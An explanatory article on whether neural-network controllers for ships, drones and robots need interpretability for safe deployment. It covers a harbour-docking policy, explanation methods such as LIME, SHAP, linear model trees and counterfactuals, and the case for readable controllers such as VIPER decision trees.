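# Explaining neural network controllers for ships, drones and robots: does safe deployment require interpretability?

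## What a learned controller is and what it would mean to explain it

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. On a ship, it uses position, heading and speed to set the rudder and thrusters; on a drone, it sets the speed of each motor. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as formulas with a few adjustable numbers, but over the past decade or so they have also begun to train them. A learned controller, which researchers call a policy, is a function, usually a neural network, whose internal numbers come from training.

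The usual training process is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The policy issues commands, normally in a simulator, a reward function written by the engineers scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring commands become more likely. When the policy is a neural network with several layers, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. The engineers choose the goal and the scoring but not the strategy. This is useful when a good strategy is hard to write down, but it leaves the engineers with a black box. They can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. People who build, approve and supervise such machines disagree about whether that rules out safe use.

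### A network that docks a ship

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) studies a policy that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. The ship has two swivelling thrusters at the stern and one in the bow that pushes sideways. The policy is a neural network that takes in nine numbers and outputs five.

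| | Quantity | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| In | Distance to the berth, along and across the ship | 2 |
| In | Difference between actual and desired heading | 1 |
| In | Forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn | 3 |
| In | Distance and direction to the nearest obstacle | 2 |
| In | Whether the ship has touched anything (yes or no) | 1 |
| Out | Force of each stern thruster, −70 to 100 kilonewtons | 2 |
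| Out | Angle of each stern thruster, −90 to 90 degrees | 2 |
| Out | Force of the bow thruster, −50 to 50 kilonewtons | 1 |

The network has two hidden layers of 400 units each between its input and output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the nine inputs by its own nine weights, sums the results, and adds its own constant, called a bias. It passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not, which can be written as max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₉*x*₉ + *b*). The second layer does the same with the 400 values from the first. The output layer combines the second layer's values into five numbers and squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1. The program then scales them to the limits of the thrusters.

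The reward has four terms. The first gives the policy up to 2.5 points a step for being near the berth. The second gives up to 2.5 points for the right heading once the ship is close. The third subtracts points near obstacles and 600 for touching one, which also ends the run. Because the berth is part of the harbour wall, this penalty taught the policy to keep its distance from the berth, so the designers added a fourth term that rewards moving closer to it.

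The designers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much any single update can change the policy. They trained it in stages. It first learned to hold the ship at a point, then to berth from close by and to reach the berth area from outside the harbour. Training on the full task started from what it had learned in these stages. Training converged after about 6 million interactions (each one state, one action and one reward). A run lasts at most 2,500 steps, so Gjærum and colleagues estimate at least 2,400 attempts, and probably more, because early attempts tend to fail quickly.

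The simulated harbour is simpler than the real one. The ship moves as a rigid body with no outside forces on it, the reward leaves out the international collision rules (COLREGs), and any contact with the quay counts as failure, although real ships often touch it gently when they berth.

### Reading 166,000 numbers

The network has 9 × 400 + 400 × 400 + 400 × 5 = 165,600 weights and 805 biases. An engineer could print and inspect all of them.

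Suppose the engineer looks up the weight that links forward speed to unit 217 of the first layer and finds 0.31. The unit passes on a value only when its whole sum is positive, which also depends on the other eight inputs. That value then goes to all 400 units of the second layer, raising some sums and lowering others, and each of those units feeds all five commands. There are 160,000 separate paths from forward speed to the bow thruster, and many of them partly cancel. The numbering of the units is also arbitrary, so swapping units 217 and 218 together with their weights would not change the ship's behavior. The number 0.31 therefore has no meaning that holds from one situation to the next. A computer can still calculate exactly what the network will output in any given state, and how the output would change if the ship were a little faster. But the engineer has no summary short enough to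 hold in mind and use to predict the next state.

*Trajectory Planning and Control for Automatic Docking of ASVs with Full-Scale Experiments* (Bitar, Martinsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a conventional controller for much the same job, used to dock the five-metre experimental passenger ferry *milliAmpere* in Trondheim. This PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller kept the ferry on its path by correcting for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a gain. It had to correct two horizontal directions and a heading, so it had nine gains: 100, 100 and 200 for the present error, 10, 10 and 20 for the accumulated error, and 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500 for the rate of change.

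Anyone who knows the units can read these. The first 100 means a hundred newtons of force for each metre the ferry is off its planned position. Leaving aside the accumulated error and the forces the plan requires, the controller applies 200 newtons if the ferry is two metres off and standing still. If the ferry is already closing the gap at 0.2 metres a second, the rate term cancels those 200 newtons and the ferry coasts in. When the ferry's heading lagged behind the plan in the trials, Bitar and colleagues could identify an unstable hull and badly tuned gains as likely causes.

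The comparison is not quite fair to the network, because the nine gains were only part of the other system. A planner above them solved an optimization problem every ten seconds to lay out the next two minutes of movement, and a program below them divided the total force between two thrusters. No one can read the planner's answer off a list of gains either, but its aims and limits are written as equations. Because planning, path-keeping and the division of thrust are separate, an engineer also knows where to look when something goes wrong. The docking network does all three in a single step.

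### Where learned policies are at work

Engineers usually split an autonomous machine's work into perception, planning and control. Perception establishes what is around the machine, planning picks a route or heading, and control produces the forces to follow it. A learned policy can take over one or more of these tasks.

On ships, machine learning has mostly been used for perception. In its 2024 article *Autonomous ships are on the horizon*, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF judged AI well suited to serve as an electronic lookout but not ready to make safety-critical decisions. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation and then had it navigate a 17-ton unmanned vessel through real congested waters. This policy handles planning. It picks one of eighteen headings, and in the simulator ordinary PID controllers can do the steering. A learned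 policy has also handled the control step on the water. In *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran one policy on two small boats, of 22 and 5 kilograms, and it kept both to their path with an average error of 4 centimetres. The conventional controllers they had tuned for each boat had average errors of 4.6 and 4.1 centimetres. These were model predictive controllers, which use a model of the boat to forecast its motion and choose commands accordingly. Model-based control of this kind is still the standard approach. A conventional program still turned the learned policy's forces into commands for individual thrusters, which the docking network does itself.

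Drones are further along in the laboratory. The policy trained in *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) sends commands straight to the motors, and it flew ten different quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Its 2,084 parameters are very few for a neural network but still far too many to read. The network also has a memory, so the same sensor readings can produce different commands depending on what came before. Eschmann and colleagues note that a cascade of classical controllers remains the most common way to fly a quadrotor, and this approach may perform nearly as well as a learned one. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argued in *Leveling the Playing Field* that earlier comparisons had favoured learning, for instance by training the network on the exact task while leaving the classical controller with hand-set gains. When they gave both controllers the same objective,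 practice data and advance knowledge of the path, the two performed about equally well in simulation. The classical controller was more accurate once it had settled, and the learned one recovered faster from disturbances. The classical controller had twelve gains, which the researchers reduced to eight by using symmetry to merge some, while the network had three layers of 256 units.

Commercial use of learned policies is most advanced in legged robots. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, rated four-legged walking as mature, while most commercial wheeled robots still navigated with classical software, partly because learned navigation lacked safety, interpretability and the ability to cope with new settings. On the four-legged inspection robot Spot, a learned policy now works alongside the older model-based walking controller, and the policy's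 strategy is "no longer written in human-readable source code", according to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning*. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), a fully learned policy drove the same robot at over 5.2 metres a second, more than three times the top speed of its default controller. In January 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure announced in *Introducing Helix 02* that a network of 10 million parameters had replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and movement. Two further networks sit above it, one for goals and one for turning camera images into joint positions. Explaining why such a robot moved as it did therefore requires first finding out which part of the control system produced the movement.

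### Three things people call an explanation

In *Interpretability requirements*, written for a safety programme at the University of York, Ward says an explanation may be either the model itself, if people can easily understand it, or an approximation of the model. Much of the debate depends on this distinction.

An interpretable controller, such as the ferry's PID controller, is simple enough in itself for a person to follow how it reaches a command. Gjærum and colleagues distinguish three degrees of interpretability: models a person can understand as a whole, models a person can understand only part by part, and models that can only be analysed mathematically. The docking network is not interpretable in the first sense given here and fits the third category at best, because even a single unit in its second layer takes 400 unnamed values as input.

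A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box policy, produced after training by a separate method. It is often a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. For the docking network, it might attribute most of the bow thruster's force at some moment to the heading error. One way to get such scores is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the policy, and read the scores off it. Gjærum and colleagues did this with a tree of linear formulas. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the policy's. Good fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, which is whether the explanation correctly identifies what determines the policy's output. For example, the distance to the berth and the distance to the nearest obstacle shrink together as the ship nears the quay, so a surrogate could use one where the network uses the other and still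 produce matching commands.

Operator transparency means showing a human supervisor what the system detects, concludes and plans, regardless of how it works internally. A screen on the bridge could show the quay, the ship's speed and the thrust at each thruster. A screen could also draw the two-minute path that the ferry's planner computes, but the docking network maps the current state directly to the current command and contains no explicit path. To show one, the designers would have to run the network forward in a simulator and rely on the simulator being accurate.

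Three more terms from engineering concern evidence of safety, which people can gather with or without an explanation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof for every input in a stated range. It could prove, for example, that the docking network never commands more thrust towards the quay when the ship is less than five metres away and moving above a certain speed. Validation checks that the system does the job people need in the conditions where they need it. The docking network could meet its specification and still fail validation, because the specification leaves out wind, traffic and gentle contact. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the evidence is good enough. A network that has only steered a simulated ship doesn't need certification, but a real ship that carried it would. The rules for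 such ships are new. The International Maritime Organization adopted its safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026 and has not yet made it mandatory.

### Four people with four questions

Ward also asks who needs explanations and when, and distinguishes global explanations, which cover the whole model's logic, from local ones, which cover a single decision.

The developer of the docking network mostly needs global explanations, to learn in which situations the network goes wrong and what to change. Developers work in simulation, where they have time and can't damage anything, and they deliberately look for unusual cases.

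The operator on the bridge, or in a control room ashore, needs to know whether to take over now. Gjærum and colleagues point out that this person has seconds to decide, several other screens to watch, and possibly their own safety at stake. They thought scores for nine inputs were too many for someone in that position, so they grouped the inputs into four categories: distance to the berth, speed, obstacle and heading.

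The approver, for instance at a maritime authority, needs to know whether the controller will stay safe in all the conditions it is meant for. Engineers call these conditions, which include the harbours, wind and traffic, the operational design domain. Even a thousand accounts of individual dockings do not answer this question unless something connects them to future dockings. SINTEF similarly notes that approval at sea requires showing that a system can handle any situation it may meet, although the data behind it are always finite.

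After a ship hits the quay, the investigator asks why the controller acted as it did and whether it would do so again. Answering the first question requires a local explanation of a few seconds of thruster commands and a record of what the network received in those seconds. The second question is closer to the approver's.

There are four main views on what it would take to let such a network berth a real ship. The first is that the network is acceptable if a separate method explains its commands to the people who develop and supervise it. The second is that, where safety is at stake, engineers should replace the network with a controller that people can read. The third is that enough testing, in simulation and on real machines, justifies deployment whether or not anybody understands the weights. The fourth is to rely on proofs that the network stays within set limits, or on runtime assurance,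 in which a monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted controller when the learned one gets too close to a limit.

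## The view that the deployed network should be explained

The argument for deploying a network together with explanations of its commands makes three claims:

1. A network can pass its tests and still have hidden faults.
2. Explanations reveal some of the faults that tests miss.
3. People can act on an explanation in time, either by correcting the network before it goes to sea or by taking over from it once it is there.

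If any of these is false, an explanation may still be interesting, but it won't make the ship safer.

### The case for explanations

Developers usually test a model on examples that they kept out of its training. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that such tests can overestimate how well the model will perform in use, because the data it meets there are often different. Their example was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of the test posts right. Using LIME, the explanation method introduced in the same paper, they found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test posts came from the same collection,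 so the test could not reveal this. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier picked up the names of frequent posters instead.

In this case the explanation exposed a fault that the test had missed and showed the developers what to fix. But anyone who reads English can see that "Posting" is a bad reason for calling a text atheist, while it is much harder to recognize a bad reason for applying 12 kilonewtons of bow thrust.

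Maritime researchers make the same argument about ships. Gjærum and colleagues wrote that the docking network is less applicable to real problems because nobody understands how it makes its decisions, and they want explanations in addition to thorough testing. Gjærum adds in a doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics* (2023), that people may distrust a system that works perfectly well, or put "too much trust in systems that might not be trustworthy". Yoshioka and Hashimoto argue in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024) that seafarers do not trust a black box, so a learned collision-avoidance system "cannot be used in actual ship navigation until this issue is resolved".

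Part of this argument concerns acceptance rather than safety. An explanation that persuades the crew to trust the controller makes the ship safer only if the controller is trustworthy.

The expected benefits differ by audience. Explanations should help the developer find faults and the seafarer decide whether to step in. Gjærum and colleagues note, however, that the developer may know little about ships and the seafarer has no analytical tools at hand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), a master's thesis, likewise argues that explanations would give the captain a better idea of when to overrule the system. Gjærum's thesis suggests that understanding the network would help an approver establish where it is safe to use and whether it complies with laws and regulations.

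### LIME and SHAP

An engineer may want to know why the docking network commanded 30 kilonewtons of bow thrust at a certain moment. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula that approximates the network near the ship's state at that moment. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

LIME first makes many altered copies of the state, such as ones with the ship a little faster or a little further from the quay. It runs the network on every copy and records the bow thrust. It then gives each copy *z* a weight, exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original state and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, it picks a limited number of inputs and fits a linear formula *g* to the network *f* by minimising the weighted squared error, Σ weight(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

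Ribeiro and colleagues chose the weighting by judgement. They acknowledged that no linear formula will be faithful if the network's output is highly nonlinear even close to the state being explained, and they proposed measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a question in game theory, which is how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payout. The score of input *i* is

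φᵢ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* runs through every subset that leaves out *i*. *f*(*S*) is the network's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in that expected output when input *i* also becomes known. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* if the inputs become known one at a time in random order.

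Suppose a network has two inputs, the heading error and the sideways speed. The expected bow thrust is 5 kilonewtons when neither is known, 15 when only the heading error is known, 10 when only the sideways speed is known, and 30 when both are. The heading error adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 15. The sideways speed adds 5 or 15, so its score is 10. The two scores add up to 25 kilonewtons, the difference between the starting expectation of 5 and the actual command of 30.

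The scores always add up in this way, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require missingness, which means that an absent input gets a score of zero. Their third condition, consistency, means that an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. Building on older results from game theory, they proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME does not meet all three with its usual settings.

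The proof assumes that *f*(*S*) is known, but in practice it is hard to compute. The docking network needs all nine inputs to produce a command, so SHAP cannot leave some out. Instead, it replaces them with values from other recorded states and averages the results, usually on the assumption that the inputs are independent. Inputs in a harbour are not independent, so the procedure can combine a berth 5 metres away with a nearest obstacle 200 metres away, even though the berth is part of the harbour wall. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, objected that explanations made this way depend partly on the network's response to unrealistic states, which bears on whether the attributions are faithful.

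### Whether SHAP is too slow

They also described SHAP as very computationally demanding, which was a main reason they looked for another method. Nine inputs have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, and every further input doubles the number. Kernel SHAP, a common version, therefore samples some of the subsets and estimates the scores by weighted regression. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which explains predictions of how companies ship goods, still needed 10,000 model runs per explained case, because it filled in each of 400 subsets once from each of 25 background examples. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports tests on business data with an 80-core server, in which one SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds on average and one LIME explanation about 0.1 seconds.

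In *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021) applied Kernel SHAP, LIME and model trees to a docking network and discussed how well each suits the task. The same group later cited this comparison as evidence that building a new local model for every explanation is often too slow for live use.

This objection probably matters less for the docking network than for larger ones. Ten thousand runs of a network with 165,600 weights take about 1.7 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in under a second if the program batches the runs. A network that takes in camera images has far more inputs and weights, so the amount of computation is a serious obstacle.

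### A tree that imitates the network

A linear model tree takes longer to prepare but is then quick to use. It is a surrogate for the whole policy. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input, such as whether the ship is less than 30 metres from the berth. The answers lead to one of many end points, called leaves, and each leaf contains a linear formula for every command. Gjærum and colleagues built theirs as follows:

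1. They let the network dock the simulated ship from many starting points and recorded each state with the five commands it produced.
2. They fitted linear formulas to these records by ordinary least squares.
3. To split the records in two, the program tried a grid of thresholds on the inputs, shifting each threshold randomly by up to 2%. For each candidate it fitted new formulas on both sides and measured the squared difference from the network's commands. It kept the split with the smallest total error.
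4. The program went on splitting until it reached a maximum number of leaves, or until no split would reduce the error and leave enough records on both sides.

Limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth lets the tree grow deeper where the network's behaviour is complicated, presumably near the quay, and stay shallow in open water.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it always takes the split that looks best at that moment. It therefore misses very good splits that become available only after a poor-looking one. Searching for the best possible tree is impractical because the problem is NP-complete, and the time required can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

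The researchers' main improvement was to fix the order in which the program considers the inputs. It first looks for splits on the ship's position relative to the berth and its heading error, then on the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and only then on the three speeds. This order follows how ship guidance systems usually work. They left out the ninth input, the contact flag, because it matters only during training. With ordered splitting, a 50-leaf tree took 118 seconds to build instead of 171. The ordering also places related questions near each other, so it is easier to find the part of the tree that applies to a given situation.

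### From a leaf to percentages

To explain a command, the method finds the leaf for the current state and multiplies each coefficient *w* by the value *x* of its input. It then divides each product by the sum of all their absolute values:

attribution of input *i* = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / (|*w*₁*x*₁| + |*w*₂*x*₂| + …)

Suppose the heading error contributes 6 kilonewtons to the bow thruster, the sideways speed −3 and the distance to the nearest obstacle 1, while the other inputs contribute nothing. The absolute values add up to 10, so the attributions are 60%, −30% and 10%.

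This explanation leaves out the constant term in the leaf's formula and the path through the tree. If the constant were 20 here, the command would be 24 kilonewtons, and most of it would come from a number missing from the explanation. In a leaf whose formula is only a constant, the method gives no explanation at all. The path may lead to this leaf only because the ship is less than 30 metres from the berth, and at 31 metres a quite different formula might apply, yet the distance to the berth gets 0%. Gjærum and colleagues name both omissions as limits of their method.

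The percentages also depend on the baseline from which each input is measured. For a linear formula with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score of an input *x* with weight *w* is *w* × (*x* − the average of *x*). If a ship is 60 metres from the berth and the average in the data is also 60 metres, SHAP attributes nothing to the distance, while the tree counts all 60 metres. Two methods can therefore rank the inputs differently even when applied to the same formula. In practice the difference can be small. Carbone, in *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, found that the tree's attributions for a path-following ship looked comparable to SHAP's.

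For the developer, Gjærum and colleagues plotted every attribution at every step of a run next to the states and commands, and shaded the gap between the tree's commands and the network's. For the seafarer, they drew the thrusters on a picture of the ship and showed one score for each of the four groups of inputs. Each score sums the absolute values of the attributions across all five commands, which removes their signs. A high score for speed therefore means that speed had a large effect on the commands, not that the ship is moving fast, and it does not show whether speed pushed the thrust up or down.

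### How closely the trees matched

The data came from 1,000 starting points in the simulated harbour. The researchers used 800 of these to build the trees, 50 for validation and 150 for the final test. The table below also includes the tree from the group's first attempt, which Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas presented at a conference in 2021 and tested separately.

| Tree | Splitting | Depth of leaves | Mean error, as share of each command's range |
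|---|---|---|---|
| 681 leaves (first attempt) | Greedy | 5 to 15 | 7.6 to 9.3% |
| 467 leaves | Greedy | 3 to 16 | 3.8 to 7.8% |
| 100 leaves | Greedy, ordered | 3 to 11 | 1.8 to 2.7% |
| 312 leaves | Greedy, ordered | 3 to 12 | 1.3 to 2.2% |

Ordering the splits improved accuracy more than adding leaves did. The 100-leaf tree was more accurate than the 467-leaf one on every command, and expanding it to 312 leaves brought only a modest further gain. The 312-leaf tree's thrust commands differed from the network's by an average of 1.3 kilonewtons for the bow thruster and about 3.5 kilonewtons for the stern thrusters. Its angle commands for the stern thrusters differed by 2.5 to 3.7 degrees.

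These averages are low, but the standard deviation of the errors was two to three times as large, so there must have been many small errors and some big ones. The trees' commands also jumped whenever the ship's state moved from one leaf to another. The error in a single command can overstate or understate its effect on the ship. A wrong angle does not matter if the thruster is producing no force, while small errors in several thrusters can add up to a wrong total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total forces, and found that the tree's were similar but not identical to the network's. They also had the trees steer the ship, and the trees performed worse than the network.

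That last result matters because a tree that docked equally well could replace the network, and its attributions would then be correct by definition. As long as the network steers and the tree only imitates it, every explanation describes the tree rather than the network.

None of the trees is small enough for a person to follow as a whole. Each leaf has five formulas, each with eight coefficients and a constant, so the 312-leaf tree contains about 14,000 numbers, a twelfth of what the network contains. But only one leaf applies at a time, so a developer can trace one command by following at most a dozen yes-or-no questions and reading a formula of nine numbers. The researchers stress that they cannot guarantee the tree is the best available, and that a tree cannot learn behaviour that is missing from its data. They worked only in a simulator without the collision rules, and no developer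 or seafarer tested the displays.

In the group's first attempt, the tree and the network differed most in runs where the network failed, which may be more useful for an operator to know than the percentages. Gjærum and colleagues gave three possible reasons: the tree had been trained on too few such situations, the network's behaviour was more complicated there, or the network had never learned a workable strategy for them. Whatever the reason, a large disagreement could set off an alarm. But the explanation on the screen would also be least reliable when the network was failing, which is when the operator would need it most.

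### "What if" explanations

People often want to know why a controller did one thing and not another. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar state in which the command would have been different. For example, if the ship had been moving 0.2 metres a second slower, the bow thrust would have been 10 kilonewtons lower. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses the 312-leaf tree to find such states. The program sorts the leaves by how many branches separate them from the current one. It then searches each nearby leaf for a state that differs only slightly from the current one, and in few inputs, but leads to a very different command. Finally, it feeds that state to the real network and reports the network's own command.

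This last step removes the main weakness of the attributions. The tree only guides the search, so the network would issue the reported command in the reported state. The explanation is therefore true, though another state might provide a better one.

It may still be useless, because the search can return a state that could never occur. The researchers show this with a pendulum whose position is given by the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its free end. Since the end always lies on a circle, changing only one coordinate almost always gives an impossible position. They solved the problem by using the pendulum's angle instead, but they expect a similar fix to be much harder for the docking network, whose inputs depend on each other in more complicated ways.

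A counterfactual for the docking network took 0.036 seconds on average to compute on a laptop-class processor. Reading it takes longer, so the limit on acting in time is the person, not the computer. An explanation of a docking command involves so many inputs and outputs that the researchers presented it as a table, and they left open how much it would help anyone. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) continues work on this kind of explanation at sea, with contrastive explanations for people who supervise autonomous ships.

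### A collision-avoidance controller designed for explanation

LIME, SHAP and model trees explain a trained network from the outside. Yoshioka and Hashimoto instead designed a controller whose own structure would provide part of the explanation. In their simulation, a ship sails towards a waypoint among up to six other ships, and every five seconds the network sets the rudder to an angle between −5 and 5 degrees.

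Yoshioka and Hashimoto's training method uses two networks. The actor steers the ship, and the critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring. An ordinary critic gives one number for the whole situation. Theirs has one part that scores progress towards the waypoint and another that scores each nearby ship separately, and it adds these scores to get the total. A low score for a ship indicates predicted danger from that ship.

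They then compared the score for the chosen rudder angle with the score for sailing straight ahead. Ten minutes into one run, the ship turned right and the collision-avoidance score rose. Two and a half minutes later, it turned left, and the waypoint score rose while the avoidance score fell. They interpreted the second turn as the ship returning to its route at slightly greater risk.

They also gave the actor an attention mechanism, which assigns each nearby ship a weight and uses the weights to combine information about the ships. The weights always add up to 1, so some ship gets attention even when none is dangerous. In one run, an overtaking ship received almost all the attention after all risk of collision had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto concluded that attention alone does not show the purpose of the controller's actions. They multiplied each ship's attention weight by its danger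 score and called the product "intention".

This measure takes almost no computation, so a screen on the bridge could show it live, and "the ship on the right matters most now" is much closer to how a seafarer thinks than a percentage for sideways speed. But the danger score comes from the critic, a network that was used to train the actor and does not steer. The measure therefore combines something the controller uses with a different network's estimate of the danger. The two ways of reading intention also gave different results for about five minutes of the run on which the researchers compared them, and the researchers say that experts will have to help judge which is better.

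The reward in this study covers danger and progress but has no term for the collision rules. That is a large omission. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that a fault-tree analysis of 513 collisions found violations of those rules to be the biggest contributing factor. An officer who sees which ship the controller is avoiding still does not know whether it is giving way as the rules require.

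Hashimoto said of such explanations, "I think we can earn the trust of maritime workers", in a statement from Osaka Metropolitan University headlined *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025). The headline goes beyond what the study tested, because no maritime workers took part in the experiment. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025), found a "notable lack of validation" of this kind across research on autonomous vessels.

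### Whether explanations have exposed faults in controllers

Research on drones and robots mostly uses the same tools. Remman and Lekkas, in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applied SHAP to a network that steers a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers often move from explaining single decisions to explaining the whole policy by calculating SHAP scores for every state in one or more runs and looking at them together.

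*ReShap* (2026) combines this with surrogates. The method runs the trained policy, calculates SHAP scores for each state it visits, and fits decision trees and linear models to the full record. This keeps the surrogate close to what the policy normally does, but it is also a weakness for safety, because a fault that appears only in rare states will be missing from the record, as it would be from an ordinary test.

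In *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025), a language model turns SHAP scores into sentences about why a drone switched from one radio mast to another. A neural network chooses the mast, but that choice is not part of flying the drone. The researchers warn that the language model may invent reasons, and restrict it with fixed templates and human checks. Sentences are easier to read than scores, but writing them adds another step at which the explanation can misdescribe the neural network.

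The claim that explanations reveal faults that tests miss therefore has good support from research on classifiers but little from research on controllers. Neither the docking studies by Gjærum's group nor the collision-avoidance study reports a controller fault found by reading an explanation. The docking network's one clear fault during training, its tendency not to approach the berth, was visible in the ship's movements.

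Researchers could test the claim directly by training several docking networks, planting a fault in some of them that standard tests do not catch, and asking developers to pick out the faulty ones with and without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test with text classifiers in 2016. They asked people without expertise to choose which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and those using LIME were able to do so. The test would be harder for a ship, because participants would first need to know what counts as a good reason for a thruster command.

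## The view that the controller itself should be readable

The explanation methods described so far keep the network as the controller and add a second model to explain it. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that where mistakes can do serious harm, developers should build a model that people can read from the start.

Part of the argument is that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it in every case would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong one time in ten and nobody knows which time, nobody can rely on it. It can also match the outputs but get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model, with race as an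 input, to COMPAS scores and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same scores without using race.

The other part of the argument is that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. Many developers assume it must be, which Rudin calls a myth. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

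Rudin therefore suggested a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require the seller of a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task.

### From court records to thrusters

The docking network meets Rudin's condition about inputs, since all nine are quantities that a seafarer could name. But docking differs from predicting arrests because each thruster command changes the state the ship must act from next, while a COMPAS score for one defendant does not change the facts about the next defendant. A small error can take the ship into a state that the model handles badly, where it makes a larger error. A readable copy may therefore agree closely with the network on recorded states and still dock badly.

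Readability also helps different people here than it does in bail decisions. A judge can read three rules before deciding on bail, but a ship's officer cannot read a controller while docking. A readable controller mainly helps developers and approvers before deployment, and investigators after an incident.

Rudin gives no general definition of a readable model, because what people can follow depends on the field. For structured data, the usual measure is sparsity, meaning that the model uses few terms, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Control engineers have an advantage because they were writing sparse controllers long before neural networks were used for control. Under Rudin's rule, the developer of a docking network would have to show that the network outperforms the conventional system.

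### Copying a network into a tree

One way to get a readable controller is to train a network first and then copy it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that turns a network into a decision tree. The simplest approach would be to record the network at work and fit a tree to the records, as the docking researchers did with their linear model trees. But when such a tree takes control, its first mistakes lead to states that the network never visited, and the records contain no examples of what to do there. VIPER fills this gap with a loop:

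1. The network controls the machine, and the program records each state and the network's action.
2. The program fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree takes control. For every state it reaches, the program adds the action that the network would have taken.
4. The program fits a new tree to all the records so far and goes back to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that performed best.

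The loop comes from an earlier method, DAgger. VIPER's own contribution is to draw more examples from states in which a bad action would be costly. It samples each state *s* in proportion to

*V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*V*(*s*) is the future reward if the network continues from state *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the future reward if the machine first takes action *a* and the network then continues, so the minimum is the future reward after the worst possible action. Far out in the harbour, one wrong thruster command reduces the reward only slightly because the network can correct it. Three metres from the quay, it might incur the 600-point penalty for contact, so a VIPER tree for docking would be trained on many more examples near the quay.

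The weighting made the trees much smaller. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (counting both questions and answers), while DAgger needed 7,967. For cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one question and two answers was enough. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes.

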